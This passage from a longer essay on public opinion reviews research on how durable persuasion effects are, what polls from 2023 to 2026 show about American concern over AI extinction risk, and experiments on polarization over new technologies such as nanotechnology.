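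Short-lived opinions can still affect how people vote. County voting records from 2000 showed the temporary effects in election results too. Hill and colleagues also cite a study of college football, in which wins on the weekend before an election raised incumbents' vote share by about one percentage point, while earlier wins made no difference. If a vote on AI regulation fell in the week after a frightening news story, the outcome could depend on opinions that would have faded within a month.

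Persuasion fades more slowly in other settings. Hill and colleagues report that the drop in support for the Iraq War caused by casualties had a half-life of about 30 days. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five newspaper opinion pieces on convenience samples of elites and the general public. The pieces moved opinion on their own subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. They hardly affected opinion on other issues. Reading a full article takes more attention than watching a commercial, which may account for much of the difference. A long, well-argued article about AI could therefore still be influencing opinions when a rebuttal appears a few weeks later.

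### Experiments on people who have already heard the message

A persuasion experiment compares people who get a message with people who do not. The comparison is misleading when the second group has already seen the message in everyday life. Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined this problem, which they call pretreatment, in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012).

Suppose a warning about AI raises a person's chance of agreeing with the extinction claim from 40 to 50 percent the first time they hear it, and hearing it again adds nothing. A researcher tests the warning on a population in which 90 percent of people have already heard it. In the group that reads the warning, 50 percent agree. In the comparison group, 49 percent agree, because 90 percent of its members already have a 50 percent chance of agreeing and the other 10 percent have a 40 percent chance. The researcher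 finds an effect of one point and might conclude that the warning is weak, or that people hold firm opinions, although the warning had already raised agreement in the population by nine points.

Pretreatment can hide an effect in this way only if the earlier message's effect lasted. If it had faded within a week, the comparison group would be back at 40 percent and the experiment would find the full ten points. A null result on a well-publicized issue is therefore ambiguous, but if pretreatment explains it, the earlier message still influenced at least some people. This matters for any experiment on extinction warnings run after the publicity of 2023, because participants could already have heard both the warning and the dismissal.

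Studies of campaigns have a related problem. Hill and colleagues note that by the last two months of a presidential race, people who think hard about politics have mostly made up their minds, so the voters ads can still move are disproportionately those who answer from memory. The rapid fading of ad effects in 2000 may be more typical of those voters than of the public as a whole. When an issue is new, careful thinkers haven't formed a view yet, so an early message can influence them too.

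### Could the questions be unstable instead of the opinions?

All this evidence is based on the assumption that when people's answers change, their opinions have changed too. In 1975, the political scientist Christopher Achen objected that much of the instability in surveys like Converse's is measurement error, which vague questions can produce even when opinions are steady.

Converse's own results fit this objection surprisingly well. If everyone has a fixed opinion and each interview adds new random error, the correlation between answers should be the same over four years as over two, because the error doesn't grow with time. That is roughly what Converse saw. His test on people who switched sides can't distinguish fixed opinions from random answers either. Suppose a woman's fixed opinion leads her to agree with a statement 80 percent of the time. Her chance of agreeing and then disagreeing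 is 0.8 × 0.2, the same as her chance of disagreeing and then agreeing. If she switches, the direction doesn't show which way she leans, so her second answer can't predict her third. Among switchers like her, the correlation between the second and third answers should be zero, just as it would be if they answered by tossing coins.

A remedy is to average the answers to many questions on the same subject, so that the random errors cancel. If one question correlates at .40 with a repeat of itself, and all the questions reflect the same underlying leaning, the standard formula for the correlation between an average of k questions and its own repeat is k × .40 / (1 + (k − 1) × .40). This gives .77 for five questions and .93 for twenty. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged questions this way in broad areas such as government involvement in the economy and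 moral issues. The averages were much more stable than single answers. With enough questions, they were nearly as stable as party identification, and they predicted presidential votes almost as well.

This considerably weakens the case for widespread nonattitudes, at least on broad and familiar subjects. Many people who look inconsistent on a single question must have a lasting leaning, since averaging pure guesses would produce nothing stable. But a stable average doesn't show that people have an opinion on each question averaged. The woman who agrees 80 percent of the time might have a firm opinion and occasionally misread the question, or she might have four considerations on one side and one on the other and answer with whichever comes to mind. Averaging twenty such answers would reveal her leaning in either case, so the results of Ansolabehere and colleagues are compatible with Zaller's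 model.

Measurement error can be difficult to distinguish from a lack of opinion. Ansolabehere's slides *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* list inattentive respondents as a source of measurement error, along with vague concepts and confusing wording. But someone who isn't paying attention to a question about AI extinction is hard to tell from someone who has no view on it. Benjamin Lauderdale and his co-authors separated answers on policy into ideology, stable personal quirks and instability, and they accept that their measure of instability mixes measurement error with nonattitudes.

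Freeder and Turney (2018), working with Gabriel Lenz, found that people who knew where the parties stood on an issue had much more stable opinions about it than people who did not. Measurement error alone does not explain this pattern, and they concluded that most of the instability was real change in opinions. If they are right, people lack one of the main things that keeps opinions stable when an issue has no known party positions, and their views should drift until the parties make their positions known. The finding comes from surveys, though, and people with stable opinions may also take more trouble to learn where the parties stand.

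The measurement-error objection gives little support to the view that the public will drift together. If people's underlying leanings are firmer than their answers suggest, they can use those leanings to judge a new message.

### When the last message wins

The latest message should influence opinions most when people answer from memory, earlier messages have had time to fade, and the latest one is only days old. It must also reach people who did not choose it and have no reason to reject its source. A passing news item about AI can easily meet all these conditions for someone who seldom thinks about the subject. For someone who read and thought about the 2023 warnings, the first argument they weighed may still matter more than the latest.

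Even where people follow the most recent message, a party gap can open, because supporters of different parties may hear different messages. Hill and colleagues point out that a continuous flow of communication, such as ideological warfare between the parties, can sustain short-lived effects. Suppose one party's preferred news outlets raise worry about AI among its supporters by one point a day, and each day's effect fades with a half-life of four days. About 84 percent of yesterday's total survives until today, so the total levels off at roughly 6.3 points, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. If the other party's outlets lower worry at the same rate, the gap grows to about 12.6 points and lasts as long as the coverage continues. Two weeks after the coverage stops, the gap is only about one point. Polls taken during the coverage would show a steady party gap even though nobody in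 this example has a firm opinion or has rejected an argument.

Opinions can also drift without changing the poll average. Imagine 1,000 people who always agree with the last thing they heard about AI. One week, 500 of them last heard a warning and 500 last heard a dismissal, so 50 percent agree with the extinction claim. The next week, half of each group hears the opposite message. Now 250 people switch from agreeing to disagreeing and 250 switch the other way, so half of them have changed their minds but the poll still finds 50 percent. The average moves only when one kind of message reaches many more people than the other, as might happen after an accident or a presidential speech. Pollsters have to interview the same people again to see the rest of the movement.

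## How weakly held are public views on AI extinction?

Since the spring of 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI extinction risk. The share giving an answer that a headline could report as fear of extinction has ranged from 4 to 73 percent, depending on the question. Much of this spread arises because the questions measure different things, though people making up their answers on the spot could also contribute.

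### What the question does to the answer

On 3 April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent. An earlier question in the poll had mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have increased the concern people reported. So YouGov asked again on 7–11 April, with 1,000 adult citizens. It listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, left the question that mentioned profound risks until later, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Ten percent gave that answer, and 46 percent were again very or somewhat concerned.

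Changes like these can shift loosely held opinions a long way, as the question about Russian reporters did in the Cold War experiment. Here they did not change the total. But another result from the second April poll shows how much a few words can bring to mind. Before the interview named any cause, 43 percent said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. So at least 23 percent of the sample worried about nuclear weapons wiping out humanity but had not said, minutes earlier, that they were worried about human extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a specific event above the general one that contains it. A simpler explanation, based on the receive-accept-sample model, is that the words "nuclear weapons" remind people of considerations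 that the general question did not bring to mind.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 Americans related questions later the same month. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so for the next fifty years. When asked to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, about 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. AI ranked last among the five threats listed.

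YouGov's 46 percent and Rethink Priorities' 9 percent can both be right. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-hundred chance may still be very concerned, because everyone would die. Rethink Priorities noted that YouGov's wording doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. The time frame also matters. YouGov also asked, without setting a date, how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44 percent said at least somewhat likely.

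The drop from 22 to 9 percent when the deadline moved closer is mild evidence against pure nonattitudes, since people answering at random would have ignored the date. But anyone who sees both questions can work out that the longer period should get the higher answer, so the evidence is only mild. Rethink Priorities thought the topic was probably new to most respondents and worried that its questions might be collecting "pseudo-opinions".

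The same poll's results on AI in general gave more reason for that worry. In it, 48 percent of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31 percent expected more harm than good. In a Monmouth University poll three months earlier, 9 percent had expected more good and 41 percent more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. It also offered fewer answer options, so the description can't explain the whole difference.

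Later pollsters used still other wordings. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 poll, people picked up to three likely causes of extinction from a list that ranged from nuclear war to a zombie apocalypse. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported how many registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a mid-September 2026 Public First poll for Politico in which Americans chose between levels of risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, people said how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. A Turkish newspaper report on that poll, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın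 insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, puts the sample at 1,202. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which people rated the risk of several harms from the growth of AI.

| When | Source | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | 4% |
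| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI within ten years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
| August 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 adult citizens | AI is among the three likeliest causes | 16% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI within fifty years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
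| October 2026 | ABC News | Adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | High risk of extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| September 2026 | Blaze Media, on the Politico poll | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

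The figures are lowest when questions ask people to weigh AI against other dangers. In the August 2025 list, people ticked about two causes each, and roughly one tick in thirteen went to AI. The figures are highest when people can answer that they are "somewhat" concerned.

In the autumn of 2026, three polls with quite different wording all found between 33 and 38 percent of Americans giving an alarmed answer. In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, taken only weeks apart from ABC's, 38 percent were very concerned. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 percent saw a significant risk. The polls differ mostly in how they count people in the middle. Quinnipiac's total is 73 percent because it adds the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned, while ABC's 33 percent counts only people who saw a high risk.

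An alarmed answer is extreme, but extremity is only one feature of a strong attitude. People who gave that answer also may not have been thinking of extinction by runaway machines. A threat to "human survival" can include people using AI to harm humanity as well as autonomous AI agents, and when Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose the first and 33 percent the second. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

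The gap between Quinnipiac's 38 percent and the 18 percent who were very concerned in YouGov's second poll of April 2023 does not show that strong worry has doubled. The questions differ, and Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone a random sample, whereas YouGov uses an online panel that people sign up for. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same way.

YouGov ran a wording experiment in April 2023 on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly gave people a bare question, a version citing the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders, or a version that added the critics' reply. Support was 57, 61 and 60 percent, and YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. But with only about 330 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of four or five points. The version with the leaders' fears had also drawn 69 percent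 support a week earlier, soon after the leaders' open letter came out. Either the letter's effect was already fading or the different questions asked beforehand affected the answers.

### One question since 2023

According to Our World in Data's *Data update*, few surveys of opinion on AI allow comparison over many years. One exception is YouGov's question about extinction, first asked on 3 April 2023. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first results, and YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* covers a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more.

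| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell from 46 to 36 percent over twenty months, then recovered most of that drop. Two samples of about 1,100 can differ by five or six points by chance, so the rise between March and June 2025 may be partly noise, but the earlier fall is too large for chance alone to explain.

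The Center for AI Safety published its statement, the most widely reported warning of 2023, between that year's April and November polls. The November poll, taken six months after the statement, found no rise in concern. Either the statement had little effect, or it raised concern for a while and the effect faded, as the effects of campaign advertisements do. The share of people who were not concerned at all seems to have grown from 17 to 23 percent between the two polls, so the public debate may have given some people reasons to dismiss the claim.

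An online YouGov survey conducted 18 February–1 March 2026 (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026) casts doubt on how much of this concern is about AI in particular. It asked nearly the same question with "a technology" in place of AI, and 41 percent were concerned while 45 percent were not (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). The share concerned is within the range of the AI series. Some respondents may have thought of AI when they read "a technology". Others may have a general unease about technology that they would report whichever one the pollster named. That unease could be older and steadier than any view about AI.

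Two sets of polls showed little change in public concern about AI across the summer of 2026, when a run of incidents involving AI agents filled the news and public warnings followed. Reuters/Ipsos found about the same share of Americans seeing a risk to humankind in October 2026 as in August 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55 percent said in March 2026 that AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53 percent said so in September. If people simply agreed with what they heard last, concern should have risen.

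Flat totals like these could have more than one explanation. People who were open to the warnings may have accepted them before the summer, the pretreatment problem again. Those who seldom follow the news may have heard little about the incidents. The warnings also competed with other messages, including President Trump's claim that they were a hoax.

Flat totals can also hide individual changes of mind, because each poll questioned different people. The share who were concerned was 46 percent in April 2023 and 43 percent in November. As few as 3 percent of the public may have switched, or as many as 89 percent if everyone who was concerned in April had stopped worrying and a different 43 percent had started.

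### The same people, four months apart

None of the extinction polls described above surveyed the same people twice, so they can't show how many Americans have changed their minds about the risk. The closest evidence comes from a panel that answered questions about AI in general. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July.

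Their answers on whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on the United States over ten years correlated at .64 between the two interviews. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that correlation would mean that 82 percent of people gave the same answer twice. Converse's figure of thirteen in twenty corresponds to a correlation of .30. The comparison is rough, because the Annenberg question had five answers rather than two and the interviews were months apart rather than years. Still, views on AI's national impact were clearly steadier than the typical answer in Converse's panel.

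The .64 correlation for opinions about AI's impact is close to the .66 for the same panel's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month. Those reports will have changed partly because some people started or stopped using AI between surveys and partly because some misremembered. The opinions were thus about as steady as reports of a habit, which most people would hesitate to call nonattitudes. However, the .64 covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 panel members, presumably because it leaves out anyone who answered "not sure" at least once, and those people are likely to have the weakest views.

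Opposition to building new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, with increases in both parties. Among the people Annenberg interviewed both times, it rose 12.5 points. Their answers in the two interviews still correlated at .55. A correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it can stay fairly high while nearly everyone shifts the same way. This parallel updating shows that opinion on an AI-related issue can change quickly. Over the same months, people's expectations of AI's impact on the country did not change significantly.

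It is unclear whether views on extinction behave more like views on data centers or views on AI's national impact. Few people have a data center planned nearby, but most can picture one and its effect on an electricity bill. Extinction is harder to picture, so a single news story could sway views on it more, or people might fall back on their general feeling about AI, which the panel suggests is fairly stable.

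### A danger that few people rank

Of the features of attitude strength, the importance people attach to an issue has the clearest effects in politics, and by that measure views on AI extinction look very weak. In Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, only about 2 percent did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Most of those who named AI seem to have had other things about it in mind.

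The measure is strict because voters can name only two problems, so someone who cares a good deal about AI may still name prices and health care. Voters also tend to name problems that politicians are arguing over, and someone who expects extinction in fifty years, or thinks nobody can prevent it, has little reason to list it. But if people really believed that AI was likely to kill everyone, they would probably find it hard to leave out altogether.

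Rethink Priorities had found something similar in 2023 when it asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Seventy-two percent worried only a little or not at all. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry, and worry was linked more closely to that expectation than to the belief that AI might cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that job losses and similar harms are easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who think extinction is possible.

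In Jain's account, a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and then opinion can move quickly. He compares it with the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Overturning it was unpopular in polls beforehand, but those polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because opinions on abortion were already among the most settled in American politics, with large issue publics on both sides. Losing the ruling made opinions that people had held for years matter more. People may have far fewer established opinions on AI extinction, so a shock would have to create opinions as well as make them matter.

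### What people say they know

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 14 percent said they knew a great deal about AI, 31 percent a good amount, 34 percent just some and 19 percent hardly anything. YouGov's list poll of August 2025 asked a different question and got higher ratings, with 62 percent saying they understood what AI is at least fairly well and 55 percent saying the same of the issues surrounding it. These self-ratings reflect how sure people feel more than what they know, and Barden and Petty's quiz showed how easily people can come to feel sure. None of these polls asked factual questions about AI, as Zaller did about politics, or tested knowledge of the arguments about extinction.

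People who say they know more about AI tend to be more worried about it. In the March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. On YouGov's extinction question in late 2024, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal were concerned, compared with 36 percent of everyone. That fits Zaller's mainstream pattern, provided that warnings have outnumbered dismissals. But age may also explain the link. Young adults rate their knowledge of AI highest, and in April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those over 65.

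In April 2023, 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI tools. But in Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 54 percent of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. This suggests that worry about extinction is not just dislike of AI, since the people who disliked AI most in 2023 probably weren't the most worried about extinction.

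The share of people who say they have no opinion depends heavily on how easy it is to say so. About 13 percent of YouGov's sample in April 2023 seem to have answered "not sure" to the extinction question, and about 11 percent that November. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, the share was 2 percent. Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers read out only the substantive answers, so people have to volunteer to a stranger that they don't know. The fall from 13 to 2 percent therefore doesn't show that the public has made up its mind.

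More people say they don't know when the question is harder. In the Politico poll, 22 percent didn't know whether AI companies should pause development. In Annenberg's spring survey, 30 percent weren't sure how AI would affect competition with China, and a third couldn't say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. When YouGov asked in August 2025 how people felt about AI, only 3 percent said they didn't know, but 19 percent couldn't say whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Many people have a feeling about AI before they have formed a judgement of it. That would help explain why so few decline to say whether they are concerned, since they can answer from feeling alone.

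Answers to a repeated Quinnipiac question suggest that some people have been forming a view. In April 2025, 18 percent offered no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good in their daily lives. By March 2026, that share had fallen to 11 percent, and the share expecting more harm had risen from 44 to 55 percent.

### How little a person's background predicts

An opinion crystallizes when it becomes tied to a predisposition, such as party identity or religious belief. If views on AI had crystallized, a few facts about a person would help predict how worried they were. Travis M. tested this in *What concerns people about AI?*, a report on the website Clearer Thinking, by surveying 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025. They rated their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The list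 did not include extinction.

Twelve traits, including age, education, income, religiosity, political leaning and self-rated knowledge of AI, together explained 8 percent of the variance in people's average concern. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned. Political leaning did not predict overall concern.

Random answers could produce a figure as low as 8 percent, since nothing would predict them. But people who were worried about one issue tended to be worried about the others, with an average correlation of .48 between issues. By the standard formula for averaging questions, a score based on 16 such answers would correlate at about .94 with a second score of the same kind. The answers therefore reflected a real difference between worried and unworried people, which their backgrounds did not explain. Part of that difference may be a habit of ticking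 high or low boxes, and because everyone answered in one sitting, a passing mood could have affected all 16 answers.

Large gaps between groups can also exist when only 8 percent of the variance is explained. In April 2023, the young and the old differed by thirty points. If adults under 30 and over 65 are each a fifth of the public, and everyone else is close to the average, age would account for only about 4 percent of the variance in who is concerned, because most of the disagreement is among people of the same age. A study that reports a small share of variance explained therefore can't rule out a thirty-point gap between any two groups, including the parties.

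## Can hearing both sides push people apart on an issue they barely know?

In December 2006 most Americans had never heard of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and four colleagues gave some of them a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits, and people with different values drew different conclusions from it. The experiment, published in Nature Nanotechnology as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), is the strongest evidence against the claim that an issue can be too new to polarize.

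*Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier working paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, describes the survey in more detail. About 1,850 adults from a national online panel took part, and about 1,500 of them read only two sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. Of these, 53 percent had heard nothing about it before and 28 percent just a little. Even so, 89 percent said whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, with 53 percent choosing the benefits and 36 percent the risks. Many of these answers must have been nonattitudes.

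The answers weren't random, though. The survey also asked how nanotechnology made people feel, from "very bad" to "very good", and that feeling predicted their view of the risks about twice as strongly as how much they had heard. People who worried about nuclear power and global warming tended to feel worse about nanotechnology, so some seem to have carried over their feelings about those older subjects. But the feeling and the judgement of risk both came from the same ten-minute questionnaire, and either could have influenced the other.

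### What two paragraphs did

The remaining 350 or so people also read one paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and one on concerns, such as harm from breathing in the particles and invisible monitoring devices. On a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), they averaged 2.65, compared with 2.66 for those who hadn't read the paragraphs. Judging by the averages alone, the information made no difference.

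Kahan's group then sorted people by cultural worldview, meaning their preferences about how society should be organized. They used two dimensions based on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Hierarchical people want resources and duties to follow fixed differences such as class and gender, while egalitarians want society to ignore those differences. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference, while communitarians think society should meet its members' basic needs. The group used thirty questions to place each person above or below the middle of the sample on each dimension.

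In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues explain why such values might affect beliefs about danger. If industry is dangerous, the government has a reason to restrict it, which individualists don't want. Hierarchical people tend to hear warnings about technology as criticism of those in charge. Egalitarians already blame commerce for inequality, and communitarians see it as the pursuit of self-interest, so both readily believe that it also causes harm. The researchers call this tendency to fit factual beliefs to values "cultural cognition".

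| Worldview | Average without the paragraphs | Average with the paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Among people who had not read the paragraphs, egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, a difference that was not significant. Among those who had read them, hierarchical individualists were 0.24 points more favourable. The order of liberals and conservatives also reversed, with liberals slightly keener than conservatives without the paragraphs and slightly more worried with them.

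These shifts are small. The swing between the two most opposed worldviews is 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. If the 350 readers were spread evenly, each worldview had fewer than 90. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count chance results only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. Their design is better than their sample size, because they compared people who had read the paragraphs with people who had not and didn't rely on people's own reports of having changed.

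The experiment found some polarization by worldview but at most weak evidence of polarization by party. Republicans and Democrats both averaged 2.66 without the paragraphs. With them, Republicans averaged 2.74 and Democrats 2.62. The p-value was .11, which means that if the paragraphs had no effect on the party gap, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction 11 percent of the time. The researchers misread it as an 89 percent probability that the effect was real.

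Still, the result undermines part of the argument that new issues cannot divide people. In the invented example of phase one, everyone accepted the warnings at the same rate before anyone had attached a party label to them. Kahan's readers also had no party labels, and no named experts, but a few sentences about consumer products, the environment and privacy were apparently enough for some of them to work out which conclusion suited people like themselves.

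Reading the paragraphs barely changed the average view of people who had known little about nanotechnology (2.51 without them, 2.50 with them). Some observers had expected the public to warm to nanotechnology as it learned more, because 81 percent of those who had already heard some or a lot about it thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47 percent of everyone else. But people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to explain. Individualists were more likely both to have heard of it and to take risks lightly. The link between self-rated knowledge of AI and worry about it may likewise not be causal.

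### Experts who share one's values

Kahan's team ran two more experiments. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarizes them along with the original. In one of the two, people read arguments for and against nanotechnology, and cultural groups again moved apart when no author was named. The researchers then attributed the same arguments to fictional policy experts made to seem hierarchical or egalitarian, individualist or communitarian.

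The result depended on which expert made which argument. When each group saw an expert who shared its values make the argument it was already inclined to accept, the gap between the groups grew. When those experts argued the opposite sides instead, the groups swapped positions. When the experts' values were not consistently linked to their positions, the groups did not polarize.

The swap shows how weakly people held their conclusions. They had a lasting leaning on technology and risk, but they went against it when someone who seemed to share their outlook argued the opposite. That fits the view that opinions on new issues are easy to change, but it contradicts the idea that everyone's opinions will therefore change in the same direction. People can side more easily with invented experts than with real ones, whose records and opponents they may know about, and Kahan and Rejeski called for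 field experiments with real communicators.

The other experiment, in April 2008, tested several versions of a newspaper article on 1,600 people. When the article featured consumer goods, people with pro-commerce values saw more benefits in nanotechnology and people with the opposite values saw more risks. When it featured the government using nanotechnology to regulate industry, the difference went away. Kahan and Rejeski describe this as the opposite pattern, but according to a note to the experiment, the gap under that version was not statistically significant, so the evidence suggests that the gap closed rather than reversed.

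Two other versions described nanotechnology as a way to remove arsenic from groundwater or to detect biological and chemical weapons. Both made people in general see nanotechnology as riskier, though neither mentioned any extra danger. The researchers guess that the frightening subjects made people anxious, and the anxiety spread to the technology. If they are right, advertising AI as a defence against engineered pandemics could make people more afraid of AI.

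### Reading new facts to fit a first opinion

Kahan's readers were learning about nanotechnology for the first time. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen looked at what happens once people have formed an opinion. They ran experiments on genetically modified food and on carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy. Facts affected people's views no more than background influences such as their values did, and adding a fact to an argument made it little more persuasive. After people had formed a clear first opinion, they judged new facts in ways that favoured it.

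An opinion formed this way can affect how someone reads the next article, even if it is only weeks old. But this doesn't necessarily divide the parties. Suppose people's first opinion of AI extinction risk depends on which article they happened to see, so that half of each party starts out worried. If people then interpreted later news to fit their first opinion, opinions would harden within both parties, but no gap would open between them. A gap would open only if first opinions already leaned more one way in one party than in the other, as they might if the parties' supporters read different news.

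Psychologists call this kind of thinking motivated reasoning. In Ziva Kunda's 1990 account, people can reason to reach an accurate conclusion or to reach a particular one, which is called a directional goal. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment, published by Bolsen and colleagues in 2014, in which people read about a 2007 energy law and gave their opinion of it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. Those who expected to have to justify their opinion answered much like people who had received neither instruction. Either people already aim at accuracy when nothing brings their party to mind, or the instruction to justify their opinion was too weak to matter.

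The classic experiment on directional reasoning used an older issue, the death penalty. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported it and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One method compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side's evidence was better overall.

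Students thought the study that agreed with them was better done and more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become more opposed.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on roughly 260 students, using affirmative action and gun control. Although told to judge the arguments even-handedly, the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent longer on opposing ones, mostly thinking up objections. When they could choose what to read, they chose more from their own side. Attitudes became more extreme among students who had started with strong views and those who knew the most about politics.

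This older evidence gives some support to the claim that new issues are unlikely to polarize people. Lord and colleagues chose students for their views on a long-familiar subject, and in Taber and Lodge's experiments the students with weaker attitudes and less knowledge did not polarize in the same way. If people polarize only when they have a view to defend, most should polarize little on AI extinction, where they have little to defend. The nanotechnology experiments are harder to reconcile with this claim, because few participants had any view to defend.

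### Evidence that people move in the same direction

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested whether a message can move a group in the opposite direction from the one it argues for, which they call backlash. They ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, two with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and one with a nationally representative sample. They randomly varied the evidence people saw and compared the resulting opinions. They found no evidence of backlash, even in conditions where theories of motivated reasoning would most expect it.

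In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock extended the argument to a large collection of survey experiments. He concluded that people on opposite sides of an issue usually update in parallel when they receive the same information, though only slightly. A group that starts out more sceptical stays more sceptical, but hearing the other side doesn't increase its scepticism.

The students who said they had moved apart may not contradict this, because Lord and colleagues asked them how much their attitudes had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty would rate her support at 6 out of 7 both before and after spending twenty minutes finding faults in a study she disliked. If an experimenter then asks whether her views have changed, she may well say that she supports the penalty more strongly, because she feels surer of her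 case or because the answer expresses her loyalty, even though her rating is the same. When Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) used both kinds of question in experiments like the original, students reported that their attitudes had become more extreme, but their before-and-after ratings did not show this.

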